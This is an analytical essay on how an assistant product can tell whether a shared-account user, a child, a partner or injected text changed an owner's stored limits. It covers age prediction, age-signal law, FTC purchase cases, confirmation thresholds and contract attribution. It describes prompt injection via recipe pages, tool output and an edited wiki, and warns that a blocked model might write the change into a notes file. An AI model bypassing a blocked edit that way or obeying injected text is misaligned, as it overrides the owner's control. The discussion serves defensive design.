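An adult who ends up in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it asks for an ID, it checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. It deletes the images within seven days and passes only a date of birth or an estimated age to OpenAI. Once Persona confirms that the person is at least 18, ChatGPT removes the teen protections.

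These verification methods assume that only one person uses the account. They can work for a teenager who has their own account, but they are much less useful when a teenager borrows a parent's.

### Half an hour in a long history

OpenAI's system classifies the account as a whole rather than each session. Suppose Ana has used her account for five hours a week for two years, or about 520 hours in total. If her child uses it for half an hour, that adds about 0.1%. The age of the account, the usual hours and the usual topics still point to an adult, which is correct for Ana but not for the child. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* warns that on shared devices a minor can inherit an "adult" profile from earlier use, which leaves the system "confidently wrong". OpenAI's cautious default doesn't help here because it applies only when the system is unsure.

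If the child borrowed the tablet every evening, the prediction might eventually change. But the whole account would then move to the teen version, and Ana would lose access to things she is entitled to. No single category is right for both of them. She would probably take the selfie to get her adult account back, and her child could keep using it.

The selfie would also end the age checks. OpenAI says that it "will not run age prediction" on an account after the user verifies their age, and it offers verification as a way out for people who don't want it to guess. This is fair to Ana, who shouldn't have to keep proving her age. But the selfie, like a login, only shows who was there at one moment, and the account would remain an adult one long after a login session would have ended, whoever was using it.

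A company could try to estimate age separately for each session, but it would have only a few messages to go on. It would also have to keep examining accounts whose owners had verified their age partly so that the company would stop examining them.

### What the 12% figure measures

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays the report, puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would affect about 12 million of them. OpenAI acknowledges on its current help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate there or in its January announcement, so it is hard to know whether the system has improved.

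Even an up-to-date figure of this kind would not measure how often the system misses a child on a parent's account. Such a test presumably compares the prediction for each account with the owner's age. Ana's account belongs to an adult, so "adult" would count as correct even while her 14-year-old is typing. The system could therefore miss every child using a parent's account even if OpenAI reduced the 12% to zero.

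A more useful measure would be the share of children's sessions on adult accounts that a system detects. OpenAI can't calculate this from its ordinary records because it doesn't know which sessions are children's. It would need families who agree to log who uses the account and when.

The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put in teen mode, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects popular with teenagers might trigger it. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some users objected more to proving their age than to being misclassified, and one wrote that they would cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

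### Linked accounts and child profiles

Families can avoid some of this by giving the child a separate account. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how a parent and a teenager can link their accounts. Either can invite the other, who has to accept. The parent can then schedule quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice mode or the use of saved memories. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them while the accounts are linked. Either person can unlink them at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

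Linking accounts protects Ana's profile because a message her child writes in the child's own account, such as "Alcohol is fine again", can't affect it. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations, so the teenager loses little privacy.

But the controls apply only to the teenager's account. When Ana's child uses her unlocked tablet, ChatGPT is signed in to Ana's account, so the controls don't take effect. Quiet hours may even encourage this, since a teenager whose own account stops working at nine has a reason to use a parent's tablet.

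The parent's account also holds the parental controls. A parent can ask ChatGPT in conversation to change some of a linked teenager's settings, then review the change on screen and select "Allow" or "Deny". This confirmation step is a good way to prevent misunderstandings, and a similar one would suit profile changes. However, OpenAI's instructions mention no password or fingerprint check at that step. If there is none, a child with Ana's tablet could ask ChatGPT to turn off the sensitive content safeguard on the child's own account, then select "Allow". Nobody can change quiet hours in conversation, but the child could change them in the settings menu.

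Linked accounts can also fail when the child uses their own. OpenAI says it may alert parents in limited situations, such as a serious concern about self-harm. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. They discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and the parent's account received no alert. If a teenager had the same conversation on Ana's account, ChatGPT would attribute it to Ana, so these alerts could not work.

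A child profile on a tablet works at the device level. It gives the child separate apps and logins, so a child using it never enters Ana's account. As with separate profiles for adults, someone has to switch to it. A 14-year-old whose profile blocks an app is unlikely to switch voluntarily, and if Ana leaves the tablet open in her own profile, it doesn't detect who picks it up.

### Age signals under California's AB 1043

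Governments have started to require devices to pass on a user's age. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a device's operating system must ask the account holder during setup for the age or birth date of the primary user. It then sends apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Developers must request this range when someone downloads and launches their app, and must treat it as the main indicator of the user's age. The law firm Kelley Drye notes in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* that nobody has to verify the age the account holder enters.

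The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in its analysis *AB 1856*, explains why legislators preferred an age signal from the device to the alternatives. A child can easily enter a false birth date. ID checks spread sensitive documents across many companies and disadvantage people who have no ID. Inferring age from behaviour requires a lot of data and is unreliable at the ages that matter most. The device's signal reveals only an age range.

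According to AppleInsider, streaming companies argued that age checks tied to a device would cause confusion where parents and children share an account or have separate profiles within it. Governor Newsom asked legislators to address this when he signed the law, and in September 2026 he signed an amendment, AB 1856.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), defines the signal as information about a device's *primary* user. If a developer has clear and convincing information that a user's age is different, such as an age a parent entered for a child's subaccount, the developer must use that instead. The act imposes no liability when someone other than the primary user uses a shared device or app. It doesn't require developers to ask for the signal again at every login, though they may ask periodically.

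Ana's tablet will therefore signal "18 and over" on the evening her child uses it. Requesting the signal more often wouldn't help, because it would be the same each time. The exemption for shared devices is sensible, since a developer can hardly be at fault when the signal correctly describes the account holder but someone else is using the device. But the exemption also means this act gives developers little reason to check whether a child is using an adult's account.

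The signal could help if the child instead signs in to Ana's account on the child's own tablet, which Ana set up with the child's correct age. The app would then receive "13 to 15" from the device while the account's history indicated an adult. Age prediction would probably miss this, but software could easily detect the mismatch. The right conclusion for the developer is less clear. If Ana had verified her age with an ID, the developer might treat that as clear and convincing information and ignore the signal, although the ID shows only Ana's age.

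Other states have gone further. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reports that by October 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws requiring app stores to verify ages and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval. Verification would catch a child who lied about their age while setting up an account, but not one who opened an app that Ana had already downloaded.

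| Measure | Child signed in to Ana's account on the child's own tablet | Child holding Ana's unlocked tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Unlikely to detect the child, and stops once Ana verifies her age | Unlikely to detect the child, and stops once Ana verifies her age |
| Linked accounts | Doesn't detect the child | Doesn't detect the child |
| Child profile on the device | Could help if it blocks Ana's login or passes an age to the app | Doesn't detect the child unless someone switches profile |
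| Age signal under AB 1043 | Could reveal a mismatch, if Ana entered the right age | Doesn't detect the child, because the signal describes Ana |
| App store verification | Depends on whose store account is on the tablet | Doesn't detect the child |

The last column is discouraging but not surprising. Most of these measures check the account or device in advance, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet is using the correct account and device.

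### When children spent money on a parent's password

Companies have faced this problem before with purchases. Between 2014 and 2017, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, pursued Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases that children had made inside games. In many of these cases, a parent had entered the password to approve one purchase, but this also let the child keep buying for a period without entering it again.

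| Company | Time before the device asked again | Refunds | Change to consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million | Express, informed consent before charging, by 31 March 2014 |
| Google | 30 minutes | At least $19 million | Express, informed consent, which customers can withdraw at any time |
| Amazon | 15 minutes to an hour, in some cases | More than $70 million in charges eligible | Informed consent on newer devices from June 2014, before the FTC sued |

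Apple and Google settled. The FTC's announcement of its final order gives the terms of Apple's settlement, and the September announcement by the FTC (2014) gives Google's. Google's system had originally been even looser. When the company introduced in-app purchases in 2011, it required no password, so a child could tap on pop-up boxes and run up charges that Google's employees called "family fraud".

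Amazon fought the FTC's complaint, which alleged that Amazon also began without a password and from March 2012 required one only for single purchases above $20, so children could still make any number of smaller ones (FTC, 2014). According to the complaint, one girl ran up $358.42, and some parents said that children too young to read had made purchases by pressing buttons at random. A court found in 2016 that Amazon had broken the law but refused to issue an order against similar conduct in future, as the Benton Institute's *FTC, Amazon to Withdraw Appeals, Paving Way for Consumer Refunds* recounts. Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, and the FTC (2017) then announced that Amazon was offering refunds for charges from November 2011 to May 2016.

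In the FTC's case against Apple, *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) explains that Apple could keep its 15-minute window as long as it told parents what they were agreeing to. A few words on the existing password prompt would have been enough. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that the problem affected a tiny percentage of customers and that Apple already had enough incentive to disclose the window. Ramirez and Brill replied that a large company may not harm many people just because they are a small share of its customers.

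Another objection was that parents are responsible for their own children. The FTC agreed, but said Amazon still had to tell account holders clearly how its payment system worked. Parents need that information to know what to supervise.

A system can verify someone's identity correctly and still approve something that person never saw. Apple correctly authenticated customers when they typed their passwords, but it mistakenly treated that one approval as covering everything the child did in the next 15 minutes. An assistant makes the same mistake over a much longer period if it uses a session from Monday to approve a profile change on Thursday.

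Disclosure is a less effective remedy here. An assistant could warn Ana at login that anyone holding her tablet will be able to change her profile, but she would probably have forgotten the warning by the time she left the tablet on the sofa. Disclosure works better for a 15-minute window, because a parent who knows about the window can keep the device until it closes. For a lasting limit, having no window would be safer, so that each approval covers only the change on the screen.

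Amazon's $20 threshold shows the risk of checking only the largest changes. If an assistant asks for a fingerprint before deleting Ana's limit on alcohol, but not before saving "wine sauces are fine" or "include restaurants with good wine lists", someone could undo most of the limit without a fingerprint. To prevent this, the assistant would have to ask for one before saving anything that weakens the limit.

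Preferences are also harder to correct than purchases. Charges appear on a bill with a date and an amount, which is how thousands of parents found out about them. A changed preference may show up only as an odd restaurant suggestion weeks later, and a refund can't undo the effect of that suggestion on someone in recovery. However, the FTC's cases concerned unauthorised charges, so they don't establish any legal duty to protect a profile.

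### Adults who write like children

None of these measures detects the child on Ana's tablet, so a designer might want the model to look for signs that a child is writing, such as spelling mistakes, short sentences, slang and questions about cartoons. This would sometimes work with a seven-year-old.

A test that guesses age from a person's messages would also misjudge some adults. Someone with a learning disability may write in short, plain sentences and love a programme made for children. Someone with dyslexia may spell as a ten-year-old does. A person who can't speak or type easily may build messages from a board of symbols, which produces phrases like "want pizza no cheese". Second-language speakers often use simple vocabulary, especially in their first years in a country. Even a test with a low average error rate could misjudge one of these people almost every day, because the way they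 write doesn't change.

Mistaking an adult for a child does more harm when it blocks a profile change than when it restricts ordinary content. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode loses access to some material and can restore it with a selfie, which is annoying and, for some, intrusive. An assistant that refuses an adult's preference change because the message sounds childish takes away that person's say over their own food, health or limits. Many disabled people have often had others decide such things for them. Repeated demands for proof also conflict with the European Data Protection Board's principle that age checks should be "the least intrusive possible", quoted in *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025).

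An assistant might reasonably give a careful answer to a question about mixing spirits, even on fairly weak evidence that a child is asking. A child who gets advice meant for adults may come to serious harm, while an adult who gets a cautious answer usually suffers little, and OpenAI's preference for the safer version rests on this difference. But a careful answer affects only one reply, and the assistant can give it without deciding that the message wasn't Ana's.

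Wording is a poor way to identify a 14-year-old. "Alcohol is fine again" contains nothing childish, autocorrect would fix the spelling, and a teenager who wanted to sound older could ask the assistant to rewrite the message. A person's statements about themselves are better evidence than their writing style. If the previous message was "I'm in year 9 and this is my mum's tablet", the assistant has good reason to doubt that Ana sent the next one, although she might have pasted in something her child wrote.

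## What to do with a change whose author is uncertain

The assistant will often have to deal with "Alcohol is fine again" without knowing whether Ana wrote it. Ignoring the message is also a decision, because it keeps her old limit in force. Wrongly accepting the change and wrongly ignoring it do different amounts of harm, and the assistant can use that difference to decide how sure it needs to be.

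### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the profile owner made the change, given all the evidence from logins, devices and voices. Let H be the harm of applying a change that the owner didn't make, and B the harm of refusing one that the owner did make. Correct decisions count as zero harm. Then:

expected harm of applying = (1 − p) × H

expected harm of refusing = p × B

Applying the change is better when (1 − p)H is less than pB, which rearranges to:

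p > H / (H + B)

If wrongly lifting Ana's limit is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the assistant should lift it only if it is at least 90% sure that Ana wrote the message. If it is 80% sure, it should keep the limit, even though the message is probably hers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about bank cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In the paper's example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. It loses $20 if it refuses a genuine payment and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. On those figures, the bank should approve a $20 payment if it is more than 66% likely to be genuine, but a $1,000 payment only if it is more than 96% likely to be.

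Only the ratio of H to B matters, so a designer doesn't have to assign a value to a relapse. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Change | H compared with B | Apply if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the alcohol limit for good | 9 times | 90% |
| Lift the alcohol limit for one conversation, if most of the harm could happen that evening | 8 times | 89% |
| Relax a milder limit for one conversation | Equal | 50% |
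| Tighten the alcohol limit | Half | 33% |

The last row shows why an assistant can accept a stricter limit on weaker evidence, but this depends on the limit. If a controlling partner tells the assistant never to discuss renting a flat, H is large and the assistant should require stronger evidence that the change came from the user.

The percentages may look more exact than they are, because nobody can measure these harms precisely. But a designer who sets any threshold implicitly chooses a ratio between them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that guessed from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut let users state how much each outcome mattered to them or set the thresholds directly. Ana could do something similar when she first sets her limit, by ticking a box labeled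 "Always ask for my fingerprint before relaxing this".

The rule shouldn't be used to weigh a person's rights against the benefits of ignoring them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a similar calculation for assistants that act unprompted, rules out treating authorisation as merely a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If the kitchen speaker has identified the person talking as Ana's partner, it should not lift Ana's limit, even if it predicts that everyone would have a nicer evening.

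### Making the change shorter

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a message came from Ana, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Reaching 90%, or 9 to 1, would take new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The best typing-rhythm test had a likelihood ratio of only 5.8 under favourable conditions.

The assistant could instead apply the change for this conversation only. A mistaken change that lasts does harm in every conversation until someone notices. If it does one unit of harm per conversation and Ana has nine conversations before she notices, H is 9. Limiting the change to one conversation cuts H to 1. If B is also 1, the confidence required falls from 90% to 50%, so the assistant's existing 60% confidence that Ana is typing is enough.

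If Ana sent the message, she has to repeat it next time. If repeating it is a fifth as bad for her as a refusal, the threshold rises slightly, to about 56%. The trade-off is still worthwhile for most preferences, such as coriander, shorter answers or a different language.

When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. *Vision* (2026), a paper on how future assistants could handle uncertainty, gives the example of a home assistant that adjusts the lights in a familiar situation but only suggests doing so in a new one.

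A time limit helps much less when one conversation is enough to do serious harm. If a false change leads Ana to a bar on Thursday night, restoring her limit on Friday does little to help. In the table, eight of the nine units of harm could occur that evening, so shortening the change lowers the threshold by only one percentage point. Similarly, if someone lifts a rule against mentioning her recovery and the speaker then tells a dinner guest about it, the guest will still know after the rule is restored.

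"This conversation" also needs a definition. Some people keep one chat open for months, so the change should expire after a few hours even if the chat hasn't ended. The software must also keep the change out of long-term memory, or a background process may turn it into a lasting preference.

### Checking, waiting and undoing

Horvitz added asking as a third option, alongside acting and doing nothing. Let Q be the burden of a check, and assume for now that the check always gives the right answer. Checking is better than refusing the change when Q is less than pB, and better than applying it when Q is less than (1 − p)H. With H = 9, B = 1 and Q = 0.1, the assistant should check whenever p is between 10% and about 99%. At 95%, applying the change is better than refusing it, but a fingerprint check is better than either. Below 10%, the message is so unlikely to be Ana's that it isn't worth interrupting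 her.

The quickest check is a **fresh login** for this one change, preferably with a fingerprint or a PIN that the family doesn't know. It takes Ana a few seconds on her phone. A kitchen speaker can't do this check alone, and the check fails on the tablet if her child's fingerprint also unlocks the key.

**Separate-channel confirmation** means checking with the owner through a channel that the person typing may not control. The software might show "Allow suggestions of drinks and bars from now on?" on Ana's phone and require her fingerprint to approve it. Emailing her a link would be weaker, because the tablet on the sofa may be signed in to the same mailbox. Text messages can also appear on several devices. The approval needs to require something the other person doesn't have, so using a second app on the same tablet may not be enough.

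If Ana can't respond at once, the software can hold the change as **pending**, storing the proposed entry but keeping the old one in force until she decides. For someone whose phone dies while they're choosing wedding wine in a shop, the delay amounts to a refusal. A pending change that loosens a limit should lapse if nobody confirms it, because automatic approval after a week would let anyone get the change through by waiting.

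**Notifying the owner afterwards** can shorten an error but doesn't prevent it. If Ana reads the notice after two conversations instead of finding out after nine, H falls from 9 to 2 and the bar from 90% to 67%. That makes notices useful for everyday preferences. They help less with her alcohol limit, for the same reason that a time limit helps less there.

A log that keeps the old entry lets the user undo the change. OpenAI asks its models to prefer actions the assistant can easily reverse over those the user would have to reverse. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model offers to archive them instead.

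Notices can also endanger Ana if a controlling partner holds the account, because an automatic email could reveal that she removed the partner's instruction. The person an entry concerns should receive the notices about it, choose how they arrive, and be able to turn them off. A vague message such as "A setting has changed" reveals less, but it still gives a suspicious partner a reason to look. If the partner controls every device in the house, there may be no safe way to notify her, and the assistant shouldn't send a confirmation just because its usual procedure calls for one.

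### What "are you sure?" can and can't settle

Asking in the same chat is the easiest check, but it gives the assistant almost no evidence about identity. Suppose Ana would answer "yes" 97% of the time after lifting her own limit. A 14-year-old who lifted it on purpose would probably say "yes" just as often, so the likelihood ratio is 97/97, or 1, and the answer leaves p unchanged. LookOut was unsure what its user wanted, so it could learn by asking them, but here the assistant is unsure who is answering.

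Asking "For this answer, or from now on?" can still clear up what somebody meant. If the partner says "ignore that, alcohol is fine", they may only want a wine suggestion for tonight.

Asking the user also works when the doubtful text came from a document and there is little doubt about who is in the chat. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page. An attacker has edited the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point out those instructions and ask whether the user really wants to follow them, because the attacker can't answer the question.

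Ana can also say whether she intended a change that came from a friend's message she pasted in. Suppose she says "yes" to 97% of the changes she intended and to 5% of those that slipped in with pasted text. A "yes" is then about 19 times as likely (97/5) if she intended the change, so it raises the probability that she did from 50% to 95%. This assumes that she reads the question.

### People who approve without reading

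Many people don't check a request carefully before approving it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on screen. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

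The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain without habit or fatigue. If Ana approved unintended changes at the testers' rate of 86%, her "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 97/86 and raise the probability from 50% to only 53%.

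Smaller studies suggest a similar pattern. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such standing permissions silently widen what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat Ana's last twenty approvals as a reason to skip the next check.

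The content of a prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) split 80 volunteers into groups, showed each group a different kind of prompt, and had them judge an agent's proposed actions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

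| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

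Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence added about eight percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. Half of the proposals were unsafe, so these volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad request in a thousand.

A good prompt for Ana would quote her words from March and say what approving the change would do: "You asked never to see drinks or bars. Approving this allows them in every future conversation." It could also offer a "Just for tonight" option. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the system offered them in a convenient form. The prompt should appear only on a screen Ana has unlocked, because quoting the limit to anyone else would reveal it.

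Asking less often probably helps too. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans differ from commands in more than frequency, and users may reject them over taste. But OpenAI warns that asking about trivial actions can train people to confirm everything. If the assistant asks Ana for a fingerprint to confirm a change about coriander, she will be less likely to read the question when the change is about alcohol.

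### The five messages again

The probabilities below are invented, and the bar for lifting Ana's limit is 90%.

| How the words arrive | What the assistant can tell | p | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana types them on her phone | Her own phone, which nobody else usually uses | 95% | Ask for a fingerprint, then apply the change |
| Her partner speaks to the kitchen speaker | The voice doesn't match Ana's | 5% | Refuse, but answer the partner's question as a guest's |
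| Her 14-year-old types on her tablet | An open session on a tablet that the family shares | 70% | Hold the change as pending and confirm on Ana's phone |
| A recipe site contains them | The text came from a tool | Near 0 | Ignore them and don't ask |
| A travel-booking agent relays them | Valid credentials, but no power over the profile | 60% | Hold the change and show Ana the exact entry on her phone |

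If Ana had typed the message on the tablet herself, the assistant would have had the same evidence and responded in the same way. She would have had to approve the change on her phone, which her child could not have done. The check makes a false rejection only a mild nuisance for her, which is easier than making the assistant better at guessing who typed the message.

A smart speaker that can't tell voices apart might start with a 50% chance that the request came from Ana. In that case, it should hold the partner's change and confirm it with Ana. Anyone in the kitchen can hear the reply, so the device should say something neutral, such as "I can't change that from here".

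Asking Ana about the recipe page would let any website put a question in front of her, and some of those questions would eventually get a careless "yes". The travel agent's message is worth asking about because Ana may well have said something like it. Even if p were 99%, the agent's word alone wouldn't be enough to change her profile, since she never gave the agent that power.

### How contract law attributes a message

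Courts and legislators have dealt with uncertain authorship for decades, mostly in trade. Their rules are useful for separating some questions that are easy to confuse, but they don't settle what an assistant should do with a preference.

In the United States, the main rule is section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version, the Legislature's *Section 9*, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure works well. The record's legal effect is a separate question that depends on the context and any agreement between the parties.

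A login is therefore evidence of who made a change, but it isn't conclusive. If the company and Ana disagreed about who sent the message from her tablet, the company could point to her open session, and she could show that she was at work.

Article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce goes further in favour of the recipient. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the Model Law in 1996 as a template for national legislation, and the United Nations publishes it with a guide. A message belongs to the person named as its sender if that person sent it, or if someone with authority or an automatic system programmed for that person did. The recipient may also treat it as the sender's in two other situations:

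- The recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the sender had agreed to beforehand.
- The message came from someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's means of identification.

The second situation closely fits the case of a child who knows Ana's PIN. Under this rule, the company could treat the child's message as Ana's unless it knew or should have known otherwise. If the previous message said "this is my mum's tablet", Ana would have a good argument that the company should have known. The company also couldn't rely on the rule after Ana had told it that the message wasn't hers and it had been given reasonable time to act. But her notice wouldn't undo what the company had already done.

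The guide allows a harsher result for agreed procedures. A recipient who followed the procedure might be able to rely on a message even while knowing it was false. The drafters accepted this risk to keep such procedures dependable. That may make sense between two companies trading goods, but it would be hard to defend for a limit on alcohol.

UNCITRAL (2026), a note by the commission's secretariat on combining its texts, says that article 13 mixes attribution with the allocation of risk, which may explain why legislators have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6. Those paragraphs include both rules listed above. The note also sets out the newer rule from the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. A restaurant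 could therefore attribute the travel agent's booking to Ana. Her profile isn't a contract with the restaurant, so the rule doesn't determine whether wine bars are fine from now on.

### Who should bear the cost of a mistake

None of this means that Ana must bear the cost whenever a message came from her account, or that the company must always pay. Section 9 is about who acted, and the guide to the Model Law says that the purpose of article 13 "is not to assign responsibility". The guide does link responsibility for unauthorised messages to negligence on either side, and someone who posts their PIN on the fridge has contributed to the problem.

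The commercial rules protect recipients partly because they may have relied on a message, for example by shipping goods. An assistant company usually loses little by restoring an old preference, whereas Ana may lose a great deal from a false one. The company also decides whether the product asks for a fingerprint, keeps a log or offers an undo button. So it is reasonable to argue that the law should hold the company responsible for an obviously weak check, whether or not it does now.

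Where a company sets the bar also depends on who bears the losses from errors. In Elkan's card example, the bank checks large payments because it bears the cost of fraud. If an assistant company receives only an angry email after either kind of error, it will treat H and B as equal and use a bar of 50%, even though the harm each error would do to Ana calls for 90%. But making the company pay for every false acceptance could give it good reason to refuse or delay changes, even for users who really had changed their minds.

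### What the model notices and what the product enforces

The model can recognise that a sentence reads like a pasted email, that "alcohol is fine" might mean only tonight, or that the last message mentioned somebody's mum. The software around it holds the login, the device record, the log and the settings page, and can run a fingerprint check, which the model can't do. A chat message that reads "identity confirmed" doesn't show the model that any check took place, because anyone could have typed it.

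The model should therefore propose a change to an important entry, and the software should decide whether to save it. For "Alcohol is fine again", the process might run as follows:

1. The model proposes the new entry, quotes the words behind it, and notes any doubt about their author or meaning.
2. The software checks the origin label, finds the limit that the entry would override, and looks up the bar for it.
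3. The software applies the change, holds it, asks Ana to confirm it, or refuses it.
4. The software reports the result to the model, which tells the person in the chat what has happened.

The model's doubt should make the check stricter, but its lack of doubt should never make the check looser. Otherwise, a persuasive message could weaken the check by leading the model to report no doubts. An approval covers only the exact entry that Ana saw, so the software should check again if the details change after her review, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for an agent's actions.

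An automatic check like Anthropic's can't replace the approval of the user who set the profile, even though Anthropic's clearly outperformed human testers. A program can recognise a dangerous command from the text and its context, but it can't determine from the words "Alcohol is fine again" who wrote them.

The software also has to apply the rule everywhere a preference can be stored, including the model's general notes. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies them permission. If the software blocks an edit to Ana's profile, a helpful model might instead write "Ana is fine with wine" in a notes file that it reads at the start of each conversation.

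Some developers build on a model without any of these controls. The model can still ask what a message means, apply low-risk changes only to the current conversation, and say that it hasn't saved anything. To change an important limit, it can direct Ana to the settings page, if the app has one that asks her to log in again. It shouldn't claim to have verified who she is.
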